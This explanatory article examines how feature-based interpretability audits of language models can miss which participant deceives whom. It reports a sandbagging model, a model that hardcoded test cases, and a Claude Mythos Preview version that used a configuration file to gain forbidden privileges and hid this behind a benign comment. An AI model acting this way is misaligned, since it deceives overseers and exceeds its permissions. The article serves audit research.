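# What feature-based audits of AI models can miss about who does what to whom

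## What does a feature list tell an auditor, and what can it leave out?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks that turn text into long rows of numbers, transform those numbers through dozens of layers, and then predict the next word. Nobody sets the intermediate numbers by hand, so nobody knows in advance what they represent. Since about 2023, researchers have had a fairly practical way to break them into pieces that people can name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "error in code" or "deception".

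AI developers and outside testers now use these features in alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has objectives its developers did not intend. An auditor may want to know, for instance, whether a coding assistant that has just reported a clean test run was covering up a failure. Such questions are about who deceives whom, who gets hurt and who gains. Answering them requires relational content, which is information that depends on which participant fills which role and not only on which concepts are present. A list of named features can lack this information even if every entry is accurate.

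### How a model's state becomes a list

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer it computes one vector for each token, usually several thousand numbers long, and that vector is the activation. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. The working assumption is that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write in this form:

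x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, each v is the unit vector of one feature, and each weight a is the strength of that feature on this token. Most weights are zero on any given token. There can be more features than dimensions because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Because the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, a researcher can also estimate a weight by taking the inner product of x with the matching v.

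Researchers find these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer vector of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the original. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation accurately from few features. The set of learned features is called a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the dictionaries missed up to 35% of the variance at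 that layer.

An SAE produces directions without names. A person or, far more often now, another language model labels each feature with a short description after reading the texts on which the feature is most active. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) propose a feature library that auditors could reuse from one model to the next. For each feature, they store the prompts that activate it most, the token positions and a model-written description. They treat the description as a hypothesis to test, since such descriptions can be too broad or based on a superficial cue.

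Auditors have two other tools that work on the same vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from activations. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a probe for whether the model represents its situation as a test. The company averaged the activations on prompts that framed a situation as a test, did the same for prompts that described the same situation without that framing, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction to look for.

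Steering means adding or subtracting a direction while a model runs to see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with a feature for unsafe and risky code, on a transcript in which the model had searched for login credentials. When the feature was subtracted, the model did its task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, but because the model refused more often. The feature seems to carry both the idea of the transgression and an aversion to it, so an auditor who sees it active cannot tell from that alone whether the model is moving towards the transgression or away from it. Templeton and colleagues had given a similar warning about their features for lying and deception, since a model can represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without telling any lies.

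### What lands on the auditor's desk

In practice, nobody reads all 34 million features. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent try to find those behaviours with various tools, including an SAE. The SAE tool ran the target model on 50 stock prompts, took the activations at a single layer and kept the 50 strongest features at each token. A second model then removed features whose labels looked low-level or syntactic, along with token positions where the remaining labels had no common theme. The agent received the rest.

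Some filtering of this kind is unavoidable, because the raw lists are too long and noisy for an agent to use. But filtering out syntax features could also remove some of the more obvious features that might represent a role, such as one for the grammatical subject of a verb. AuditBench does not test whether that happened.

A real feature list looks stranger than the simplified examples in introductions like this one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained models to underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", and another team tried to catch them. After the game, the researchers applied an SAE to one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, on 100 ordinary requests. The feature that appeared most often among the ten strongest was labelled "The assistant is explaining a programming error and its solution", and it appeared there on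 all 100 requests. The next two were "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles", on 81 requests, and "Careful explanatory language with appropriate hedging", on 68.

The top label identifies the assistant as the one explaining, but an auditor with only this list can't tell whose error it is, whether there is an error at all, or whether the explanation is honest. Taylor and colleagues say that features like this one could count as weak evidence that a model is knowingly making mistakes. They are right to call it weak. On the evaluation tasks, the same feature also ranked fifth for the unmodified Llama model from which Cedar was made, though at about a tenth of the total strength. The unmodified model's top feature was labelled as explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, but the model had not explicitly refused anything in those tasks. An auditor who took that label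 literally would have reported refusals that never happened.

These lists are better at pointing to a topic. One AuditBench model had a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation. On one version of the model, the auditing agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat access alone and in 8 with the SAE tool, because labels about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Another model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE tool returned a relevant label, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never worked out what the model did with such problems.

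### Four situations, one list

The table describes four conversations. All of them contain an assistant, a user, an error and an act of hiding.

| Situation | Example | Safety verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant hides an error from the user | Its script deleted some records, and it reports that everything ran normally | Serious: the model deceives the person it works for |
| The user hides an error from the assistant | The user knows that a figure is wrong and asks for an analysis without mentioning it | No mark against the model's honesty; at most a question of how easily users can mislead it |
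| The assistant helps the user hide an error from a third party | It drafts a letter to the user's client that leaves the mistake out | Misuse: the model is straight with the user, and the question is whether it should have refused |
| The assistant writes a story about someone who hides an error | A fictional accountant conceals a slip from the boss | Harmless in the ordinary case |

All four conversations reduce to the same list of shared concepts: "assistant", "user", "error" and "hide". From that list alone, an auditor could not tell whether to raise an alarm, write to the team that handles misuse, or close the file.

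Real lists are longer, and the extra entries sometimes help. The letter might activate a feature for clients or business correspondence, and the story might activate one for fiction. These are only hints, because a model can also deceive a user about the contents of a letter or a story. The first two situations lack even these hints, because they can involve the same concepts and differ only in who is hiding something from whom.

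A sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same total whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Likewise, "assistant" plus "user" plus "hide" gives the same total whichever of the two is hiding something. This doesn't prove that language models store events as such simple sums. A network could, for example, transform one of the vectors before adding it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a construction for SAE features that each respond to one particular occupant of one particular role. A list containing the right role-specific feature, such as "the assistant as deceiver", would separate the first two rows of the table. If the entries stand only for bare concepts, however, the roles can't be recovered from their weights.

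Token positions give a little information about who did what. If "hide" is active on words in the assistant's turn, the assistant may be the one hiding something, or it may have been talking about something the user did. The position shows only where the concept came up. Rankings over a whole transcript, or over 100 of them, usually discard the positions.

### Where the relation drops out

A relation can be lost at three points between the model and the auditor's report, and each loss needs a different fix.

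A feature list may miss a relation because the auditor read activations from the wrong place. An SAE takes in one activation at a time, from one token at one layer, while a relation may exist only between tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas review several ways this could happen. A relation may lie in the difference between two token vectors, or two tokens may carry matching tags that mean nothing on their own, so an SAE might find no useful pattern to learn. The relation may also lie in attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from one token to another. If "hid" drew on "assistant" rather than "user", that may not leave a readable trace at the token the auditor picked. The obvious remedy is to read activations from more places, or to read pairs of tokens together.

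The activation may also contain information for which the dictionary has no feature. Templeton and colleagues say their set of features is incomplete, and they found that rarer concepts systematically require larger dictionaries. A dictionary is therefore more likely to miss a combination of concepts, which is usually rarer than each concept alone. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that m concepts can form m² ordered pairs. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be frequent enough to get a feature, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

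The same count is discouraging for audits. With 100 kinds of wrongdoing and five parties (say the assistant, the user, the developer, the user's employer and a stranger), there are 20 ways to choose a wrongdoer and a different victim, which makes 2,000 combinations. Most of these will hardly ever occur in the SAE's training text, so the SAE will develop a feature for "deception" long before it develops one for "the assistant deceives the developer".

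Finally, a feature may track the relation while its label omits it. For example, a feature might be active only when the assistant conceals its own mistake, but someone who sees twenty snippets about concealed mistakes might label it "concealing errors".

The usual checks would probably not catch a label that leaves out who does what to whom. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes the standard scores, two of which test whether a label helps to tell texts that activate the feature from randomly chosen texts that do not. Random texts seldom contain a user concealing an error from an assistant, so a label that mentioned the concealment but not the roles would still score well. Only a comparison with texts in which the assistant conceals an error from the user would expose the omission.

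It is hard to tell how often labels leave something out. Kim and colleagues studied the 16,384 features of one dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-9b model. Three experts each judged roughly a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Depending on the expert, only 45 to 51% of the features counted as "well explained". Most of the others had no coherent pattern to explain. Between 243 and 731 counted as "missed context", meaning that the label omits a topic, domain or tone that the examples share.

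These numbers are uncertain because the classifier's extended judgements matched a later reference set poorly and the experts' totals diverged most on this sort of failure. The study did not test specifically for missing roles, so it shows that labels lose shared context but not how often they lose who did what to whom. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes posted online soon after *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, similarly warned that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, since the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active.

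A role-swapped pair, two texts with the same concepts but with the participants' roles exchanged, can help locate the fault. An auditor can take many pairs like "the assistant hid the error from the user" and "the user hid the error from the assistant", and train a probe to read from one token's activation who did the hiding. If the probe does no better than chance on new pairs, the relation is probably somewhere else, or in a form too complicated for a simple probe. If the probe works but no feature differs consistently between the two versions, the dictionary is at fault. If a feature does differ but its label fits both versions equally well, the label needs rewriting.

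### With the transcript open as well

Auditors seldom read features in isolation. Anthropic's system card shows transcript excerpts with the active features marked on the words, next to the texts that activate those features most strongly. Anyone who can see the conversation could sort the four situations in the table within seconds, without using any features. For a large share of audit work, then, it matters little that the feature list gives the concept without the roles, because auditors can see who the participants are from the text.

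That division of labour fails when the model's purpose differs from what the text says, which is also when an auditor most needs to look inside the model. Cedar is an extreme case. Its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, and the team looking for sandbagging found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, where its wrong answers looked like a less capable model's genuine mistakes.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview is more instructive because the features did add something. An early version of the model needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. It found a way to plant code in a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have, and wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment beside the code, it wrote that the purpose was to keep later comparisons of the files clean. Anthropic grants that this is technically plausible,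 and someone reading only the clean-up code and its comment might well take it for ordinary tidying. But features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as it wrote the line that set off the exploit.

Anthropic also applied an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. Anthropic's post *natural language autoencoders* reports that tools of this type revealed the same model thinking about how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. On the configuration file, the verbaliser produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". This contradicts the innocent comment and clarifies much of the purpose, but it does not identify who or what was not supposed to notice. That could have been the user running the session, a colleague reviewing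 the files later or an automated check.

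## How can a network store who did what to whom, and what would a feature dictionary make of it?

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces the problem with plain sums to 1961, when Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, described a simple form of it. Neuroscientists have long debated it as the binding problem, the question of how a network keeps track of which pieces of information belong together.

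Wattenberg and Viégas survey the schemes researchers have proposed for storing who did what to whom, and work out how each would affect a search for features. They call their arguments conjectural, and most concern idealised networks. This section applies four of the schemes to "the assistant deceives the user" and its reversal, "the user deceives the assistant".

### A matrix for each role

A network can transform each participant's vector according to its role before adding the vectors up. If x is the one who acts and y the one acted upon, the event becomes

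r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices, the same for every participant. For a small example, let the assistant be (1, 0) and the user (0, 1). Let A copy a vector into the first two of four coordinates and B copy it into the last two. Then:

- "the assistant deceives the user" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1)
- "the user deceives the assistant" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0)

A plain sum gives (1, 1) for both. The verb "deceives" can have its own vector, which the network adds in both cases.

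A real network does not have to set coordinates aside like this. In Wattenberg and Viégas's version, A and B are square, so r has as many coordinates as x and y. If A and B are random rotations of a space with thousands of dimensions, the vectors Av and Bv for different concepts will all be nearly perpendicular. A later layer or a researcher can then detect whether the assistant is the one acting by taking the inner product of r with A times the assistant vector. But twice as many directions share the space, which makes each reading noisier.

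Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, could do this with their attention heads. Each head multiplies whatever it copies from one token by its own fixed matrix before adding the result to another token's activation. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the match is loose. A single head's matrix covers only a small part of the space, nothing guarantees that different heads write in nearly perpendicular directions, and the network also applies non-linear steps.

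An SAE trained on many such activations should learn a separate feature for each concept in each role. The small example would have four features, one per coordinate: the assistant acting, the user acting, the assistant acted upon and the user acted upon. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". In general, m concepts produce 2m features with two roles and 3m with three. This prediction assumes that who fills one role is independent of who fills the other.

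Under this scheme, a feature list can in principle record who deceived whom. The original event activates the first and fourth features and the reversal activates the second and third, so an auditor with accurate labels could tell the two events apart. This depends on the SAE having learned the echoes and on the labels distinguishing them, and the labels are more likely to fail. Both "assistant" features would be most active on texts about assistants, and a labeller might well write "AI assistant" for each. The two features would then look like duplicates, and an auditing tool that merged features with matching labels would discard the only entries that recorded the roles.

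Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a way to detect this. If a single matrix maps many features onto their apparent duplicates, the duplicates are probably echoes, and knowing the matrix would help researchers organise the whole dictionary. A small-scale case, a network trained on the board game Othello, supports the idea that apparently separate directions can share such a structure. Researchers already knew directions for the state of each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) recovered those directions from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours and a matrix that combines the two.

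Even with perfect labels, the scheme can fail to show who did what when one activation holds two events. Suppose the client deceives the user and the assistant warns the user. If A marks only who acts, the sum contains "deceives", "warns", the client acting, the assistant acting and the user acted upon twice. The sum would be the same if the assistant had deceived the user and the client had warned the user. An auditor could therefore identify every participant's role correctly and still blame the wrong one for the deception.

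### Multiplying the vectors

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 that networks could bind vectors with tensor products. For two vectors x and y, the tensor product is the outer product xyᵀ, a grid that contains every number in x multiplied by every number in y. If the assistant is (1, 0) and the user is (0, 1), "the assistant deceives the user" becomes a grid with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), while "the user deceives the assistant" has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Anyone who knows one participant can recover the other, because (xyᵀ)y equals x multiplied by the squared length of y. For example, multiplying the first grid by the user vector gives (1, 0), the assistant.

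A grid of n × n numbers doesn't fit into an activation of n numbers, so practical versions compress it and recover it only approximately. For an SAE, the bigger problem is the number of combinations. Every ordered pair has its own direction, so 1,000 participants produce 1,000,000 directions, compared with 2,000 echo features under the matrix scheme. Including the action in the product would also distinguish the deceiving client from the warning assistant, but 100 actions would raise the number of directions to 100 million.

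Most of these combinations would be too rare for an SAE to learn, so the activation would contain the relation but the dictionary would have no entry for it. Wattenberg and Viégas use "dark matter" to mean information that a network represents but the usual methods miss. The gaps would probably be uneven. If the training text contains many sellers who deceive buyers and few buyers who deceive sellers, the dictionary may have a feature only for the first. An auditor who finds no feature for "the assistant deceives the developer" has therefore learned very little about whether the model represents it.

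Smolensky's scheme doesn't have to multiply participants by each other. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the more common version, in which each participant is multiplied by a vector for its role. The sentence "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object

where ⊗ stands for the product. With a few fixed roles, this is the matrix scheme in another notation, since multiplying by a fixed role vector is a fixed linear operation on the participant, just as A and B are. The number of features an SAE would need depends on whether a network multiplies participants by a handful of roles or by one another.

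There is some evidence on both sides. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) studies models that turn a scene into a single vector, and tests simple formulas for how they combine the properties of two objects. In the models that coped with new combinations of objects, products explained the vectors better than sums did. A product across both objects, the unfavourable case for an SAE, worked best, particularly when there were many possible objects. McCoy and colleagues, however, closely approximated activations from seven language models using products of words and positions, which requires far fewer directions.

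McCoy and colleagues also tested whether networks store each pairing of word and role as an unrelated unit. They fitted their formula to a network's activations while withholding certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on the withheld pairings. If the pairings were unrelated, the formula could only guess at the missing ones, and for a sequence of n pairings the best guess would be right one time in n! (one in six when n is three). For nearly all the networks, the formula did substantially better. A network's vector for a pairing therefore follows from the word and the role. An ordinary SAE has no such rule and needs enough examples of each pairing to learn a direction for it, so an event can be missing from the dictionary even when the model stores it in a regular way.

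One remedy is to add terms to the SAE's decoder for products of two or three feature strengths, as *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper gives the example of "Starbucks". A standard SAE must either give the word its own feature or represent it as "star" plus "coffee", which looks the same as a text that happens to mention both. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, the strength of the learned products had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features appeared together, so the products were not just recording co-occurrence.

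This helps with compounds but would not supply missing roles. The product of two feature strengths is the same in either order, so "assistant" times "user" gives the same number regardless of who is deceiving whom. The auditor would still need features that are specific to a role.

### Tags shared between tokens

A language model could also spread an event over several tokens. One way is to give tokens that belong together the same binding ID, a vector that works as a tag and has no meaning of its own. Two tokens t₁ and t₂ belong together if

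A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂

where A_id is a matrix that extracts the tag. Experiments that Wattenberg and Viégas cite suggest that some transformers do something like this.

In the text "The assistant lied and the user fell for it," the model might tag "assistant" and "lied" with (0.3, −0.9), and "user" and "fell" with (−0.7, 0.2). If the user had lied and the assistant had fallen for it, "user" would share a tag with "lied", and "assistant" with "fell". The numbers are arbitrary and could be different in the next conversation, as long as the liar's tag matches the tag on the lie and differs from the others.

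At the word "assistant", an SAE receives the assistant vector plus a tag, and it should easily learn a feature for the assistant. But tags don't have to form clusters, so Wattenberg and Viégas expect that SAEs and ordinary probes may find no useful signal in them. If some tag values did recur often enough for the SAE to learn directions for them, the texts that most activated those directions would share no theme. A labeller would probably mark the directions as uninterpretable, and would be right to do so, because a tag has meaning only when it matches another tag.

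The relation is lost because the auditor reads tokens separately, so a larger dictionary or better labels would not help. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training SAEs on the differences between pairs of token vectors. This would suit any relation that produces a characteristic difference, as grammatical relations may in BERT, an older language model. It is less suited to matching tags, which cancel out when one vector is subtracted from the other. Comparing the two tags directly would easily detect the match, but an SAE might miss it because it detects directions that are present.

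### Pointers to a position

In software, a pointer is a reference to a place in memory where some data can be found. A network could similarly add to one token a reference to the position of another:

r = tᵢ + A_r pⱼ

Here tᵢ is the token's own vector, pⱼ is a vector for position j, and A_r is a matrix for the type of relation. In "The assistant deceives the user", "assistant" is the second word and "deceives" is the third. A token in a chatbot can draw only on what comes before it, so "deceives" could point back to position 2 for its subject, and "user" could point back to "deceives".

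In the reversal, "The user deceives the assistant", the word "deceives" is again third and again points to position 2. Its activation could be identical in the two sentences, and the difference would then lie entirely in what is at position 2. An SAE applied to "deceives" would not reveal who the deceiver is. At best it might learn a feature for "the subject is the second word", which is true of both sentences.

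The deceiver's identity reaches "deceives" only when an attention head follows the pointer and copies the information there. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study that found heads apparently doing this to connect an entity with information about it elsewhere in the text. Once a head has written the copied vector into the activation, the network is back to the matrix scheme, and role-specific features become possible again. So a relation might be absent from an early layer's features but present in a later layer's. An audit tool that takes activations from a single layer, like the one in AuditBench, may be using a layer that is too early.

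McCoy and colleagues found signs that roles are spread over tokens in this way in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They edited the model's activations to make it behave as if its input had been different. To replace one word with another, it was nearly enough to edit the activations of that word's own token. To move a word to a different role, they also had to edit the later tokens, and success dropped substantially if they didn't. They conclude that a word's identity is fairly local and that structure is more distributed. Their result does not show whether the model uses tags or pointers, but either would be a problem for an auditor who inspects only the most suspicious token.

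### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Echo features could also cause a problem for auditors who use features to change a model's behaviour. Several research groups have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is not the best one for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy and use a hypothetical example to show how echoes might produce it.

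Suppose a layer adds to each token a transformed copy of the token before it, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. If v is the direction for toxic content before this layer, there are two such directions after it: v for toxic content in the current token, and Av for toxic content in the previous one.

A researcher now trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word. Since that token is never toxic itself, v is of no use to the probe, and the training settles on Av. The probe may detect toxic prompts very well. The researcher then tries to make the model less toxic by subtracting Av from every token. But the model's next word may depend mainly on whether the present token is toxic, and v is still there. The right correction would be closer to

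t − c₁v − c₂Av

with different amounts c₁ and c₂, which the researcher would have to find by experiment.

Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge a more mundane explanation for such discrepancies, which is that a probe can pick up something that accompanies a behaviour without affecting it. An auditor who subtracts a "deception" feature and sees no change can't immediately tell whether the feature was irrelevant or was one of several echoes, with the model acting on another.

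### Tests on data with known roles

Wattenberg and Viégas suggested several experiments for others to try, including building artificial activations with each of these schemes, training SAEs on them and seeing what the SAEs learn. The researcher would know exactly which participant filled which role, and therefore what the SAE ought to find.

Most work on synthetic data has studied other questions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with a million artificial activations in each of 16 configurations. Each activation is a weighted sum of directions selected independently of one another. This is a good test of whether an SAE can find the right directions when a dictionary is large or some concepts are much rarer than others, but it cannot test for roles because the directions in a plain sum have no roles.

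*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also uses plain sums, but tests combinations absent from the SAE's training data. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. SAEs did badly on the new combinations. To find out why, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower method that searches for the best set of features for each activation separately. This method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true directions, but it did not close the gap when given the directions the SAE had learned, so the main fault lay in the dictionary. This is a problem for audits even when roles are not involved, because auditors often look for combinations that are rare in ordinary text.

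The closest work to the missing test uses activations from real models, and its results are more encouraging. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* trained SAEs on six models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. It then looked for features that matched any of the 159 pairings of a word with a role, such as "actor as subject". The score was the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with the pairing than on one without it, so an unrelated feature would get about 50%.

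| Model | Share of variance rebuilt by an ordinary SAE | Score for word-and-role features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (language model) | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 97% | 94% |
| OLMo2 (language model) | 98% | 94% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding model) | 99% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (embedding model) | 98% | 81% |
| ModernBERT (embedding model) | 98% | 73% |

The SAEs in the table had no information about roles during training, but on the three language models they still learned features that tracked roles well, as the matrix scheme predicts. The ModernBERT SAE reconstructed 98% of the variance but was far worse at separating the roles, so good reconstruction does not guarantee good role features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that SAE training does not reward recovering a particular structure. It adds that when a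 search for a grammatical feature fails, the cause could be the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder.

The conditions also favored the SAE about as much as they could. It was trained only on sentences of this one form, and each occupation was the subject of roughly one in 77. Auditors usually train SAEs on mixed text, where an assistant who deceives a developer will be far rarer.

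It is also unclear whether these models encode a word's grammatical role or its position. In the test sentences the subject is always the second word, so a feature for "actor as subject" could equally be a feature for "actor in second place". McCoy and colleagues separated the two by using sentences with varied structures, including passives. They examined activations at the full stop, where language models tend to gather information about the whole sentence. A formula based on word order matched those activations much better than one based on grammatical roles. An auditor needs to know who acted, and neither property reliably shows that. In "the user was deceived by the assistant", the user is the subject and comes first, so a feature that tracked either property would wrongly identify the user as the deceiver.

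## What have experiments found about roles inside language models?

Passive sentences are a good test of whether a model stores who did what to whom, because they separate a participant's role from its place in the sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used them in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* to compare four language models' representations of sentences with people's judgments of the same sentences.

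### Same grammar or same event

The researchers wrote 94 base sentences about two people, either of whom could plausibly have done the deed. Each base sentence had four variants:

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Same event? | Same grammar? |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No |
| The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes |
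| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No |

Two of the models, BERT and GPT-2 Small, have a little over 100 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other two, Llama 2 and Persimmon, have 7 billion and 8 billion. For each sentence, the researchers took the activation at one token, which was the full stop in most models and a special summary token in BERT. They measured the angle between the activations for the base sentence and each variant. A smaller angle means the model represents the two sentences more similarly.

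In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the base sentence than the passive sentence about the same event was. The pattern was weakest in Llama 2, where it held for an estimated 77 to 91% of the sentence sets. But when about 120 people rated pairs of the same sentences for similarity, they judged the passive sentence to be much closer in meaning to the base sentence than the reversed one. They rated the reversed sentence no higher than the variant that changed both the event and the grammar.

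This could mislead an auditor who has one confirmed case of an assistant deceiving a user and searches for other texts with similar activations. Based on these results, "the user deceived the assistant" would rank above "the user was deceived by the assistant".

However, the angle between two activations is a crude measure. An activation also reflects the topic, the exact words and the grammar, and a role could occupy a few directions that hardly affect the angle. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment to look for a smaller signal.

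### Weak traces in activations, stronger ones in attention

The second experiment used 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another. The sentences had 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man", and each structure had a version with the giver and the recipient swapped. The structures were varied because, with only simple active and passive sentences, a classifier could succeed just by comparing the order of the nouns and checking for the word "by".

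Denning and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect whether the same person was the giver in two sentences, using the difference between the sentences' activations. They trained it on ten of the twelve structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible splits.

Most layers scored below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The best layer, layer 5 of GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%. Its score on individual splits ranged from 32% to 99.5%, so whatever rule the classifier learned worked for some sentence forms and failed badly on others.

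The researchers also examined attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on each other word. They did this only for BERT because the analysis required a model in which words can draw on both earlier and later words. Several of BERT's attention heads did far better than the activations. The best, in layer 11, reached 79% and did almost equally well whether the two sentences had similar structures or very different ones. In that head, the attention weight from the verb to the giver was generally higher than the weight from the verb to the recipient, wherever the giver appeared in the sentence.

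BERT can therefore pick out the giver, but this leaves only a faint trace in the activation that represents the whole sentence. An SAE trained on activations does not take the attention weights as input. The researchers did not switch off that head, so the experiment does not show whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

### How much weight the weak result can bear

BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and none of the four models was trained to follow instructions. Denning and colleagues chose models without that training because they wanted to know whether learning to predict words is enough to learn roles. Their results may therefore not apply to the assistants that auditors study now.

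They also read mostly one token per sentence and used linear classifiers, which can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. A single linear rule had to cover all 50 sets of sentences, which is harder if the model uses a separate matrix for each role, because the direction for "the man as giver" then differs from the direction for "the nurse as giver". Attention weights depend less on who the people are, so the attention heads may have had an advantage.

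The SAE features from the previous section for pairings such as "actor as subject" scored far higher, but they were tested on sentences that all had the same form. When Denning and colleagues varied the form, most of the signal disappeared, which fits McCoy and colleagues' results on word order.

Results on ordinary text look better. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four very small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them on questions such as "Who took a walk?", which a model answers by marking words in a sentence. For the test, they froze the trained layers and adjusted only the input vectors and a simple readout. The answers scored 36 to 45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct words, compared with 24 to 26 when the frozen layers had no training. Adjusting every layer for the task raised the scores to between 45 and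 66.

Training on word prediction alone had thus put some information about roles into the layers. But in ordinary text, a model can often work out the roles from what is plausible. Given the words "dog", "walk" and "take", for example, it can infer that the dog took the walk. Plausibility doesn't help with "the assistant deceived the user", because either could have deceived the other.

An auditor who reads one layer at one token and finds no sign of who acted has learned very little, because the model may represent that information at another token or use it only in its attention.

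### Changing a tag to change the answer

Most of the evidence that models track such relations comes from experiments that alter activations and check whether the model's answer changes. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the binding IDs, or tags, described in the previous section.

In their main test, a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name each person's city. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the activation at a name or a country is a simple sum:

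activation = f(e) + b(k)

Here f(e) is the vector for the name or country itself, and b(k) is the tag for pair k. "Alice" and "France" would carry the tags for one pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" would carry the tags for the other.

They could not observe the tags directly. But when they averaged over 500 texts with different names, the names cancelled out and left the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the activation at "Alice" and subtracting it at "Bob" should swap the two people's tags while leaving their names alone. The model should then say that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters, still gave the original answers:

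| Change to the activations | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Swap the tags on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Make both changes with random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the answers, so the single swaps had not simply damaged the model. The comparison with random vectors shows that the particular directions mattered.

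The tags also worked outside the task they came from, though less well. In a version with three pairs, where guessing would score 33%, the task's own tags gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from one based on short biographies only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but in one question-answering task the model used a different method.

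The vectors for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand stay where they were during the swap. Someone reading a list of features for those names and places could therefore see much the same list before and after, even though the model's answers reverse.

### Models that get the answer without tracking the pairs

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked why models develop binding IDs. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall".

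To test for binding IDs, they averaged the final token's activation over many sequences with a question about the first pair, and separately over many with a question about the second. In new sequences, they subtracted one average from the final token's activation and added the other. If the network uses the ID, it should then output the other pair's attribute. The flip rate is the share of sequences on which it does. They calculated the averages from half of the names and tested on the other half, so the result could not depend on particular names.

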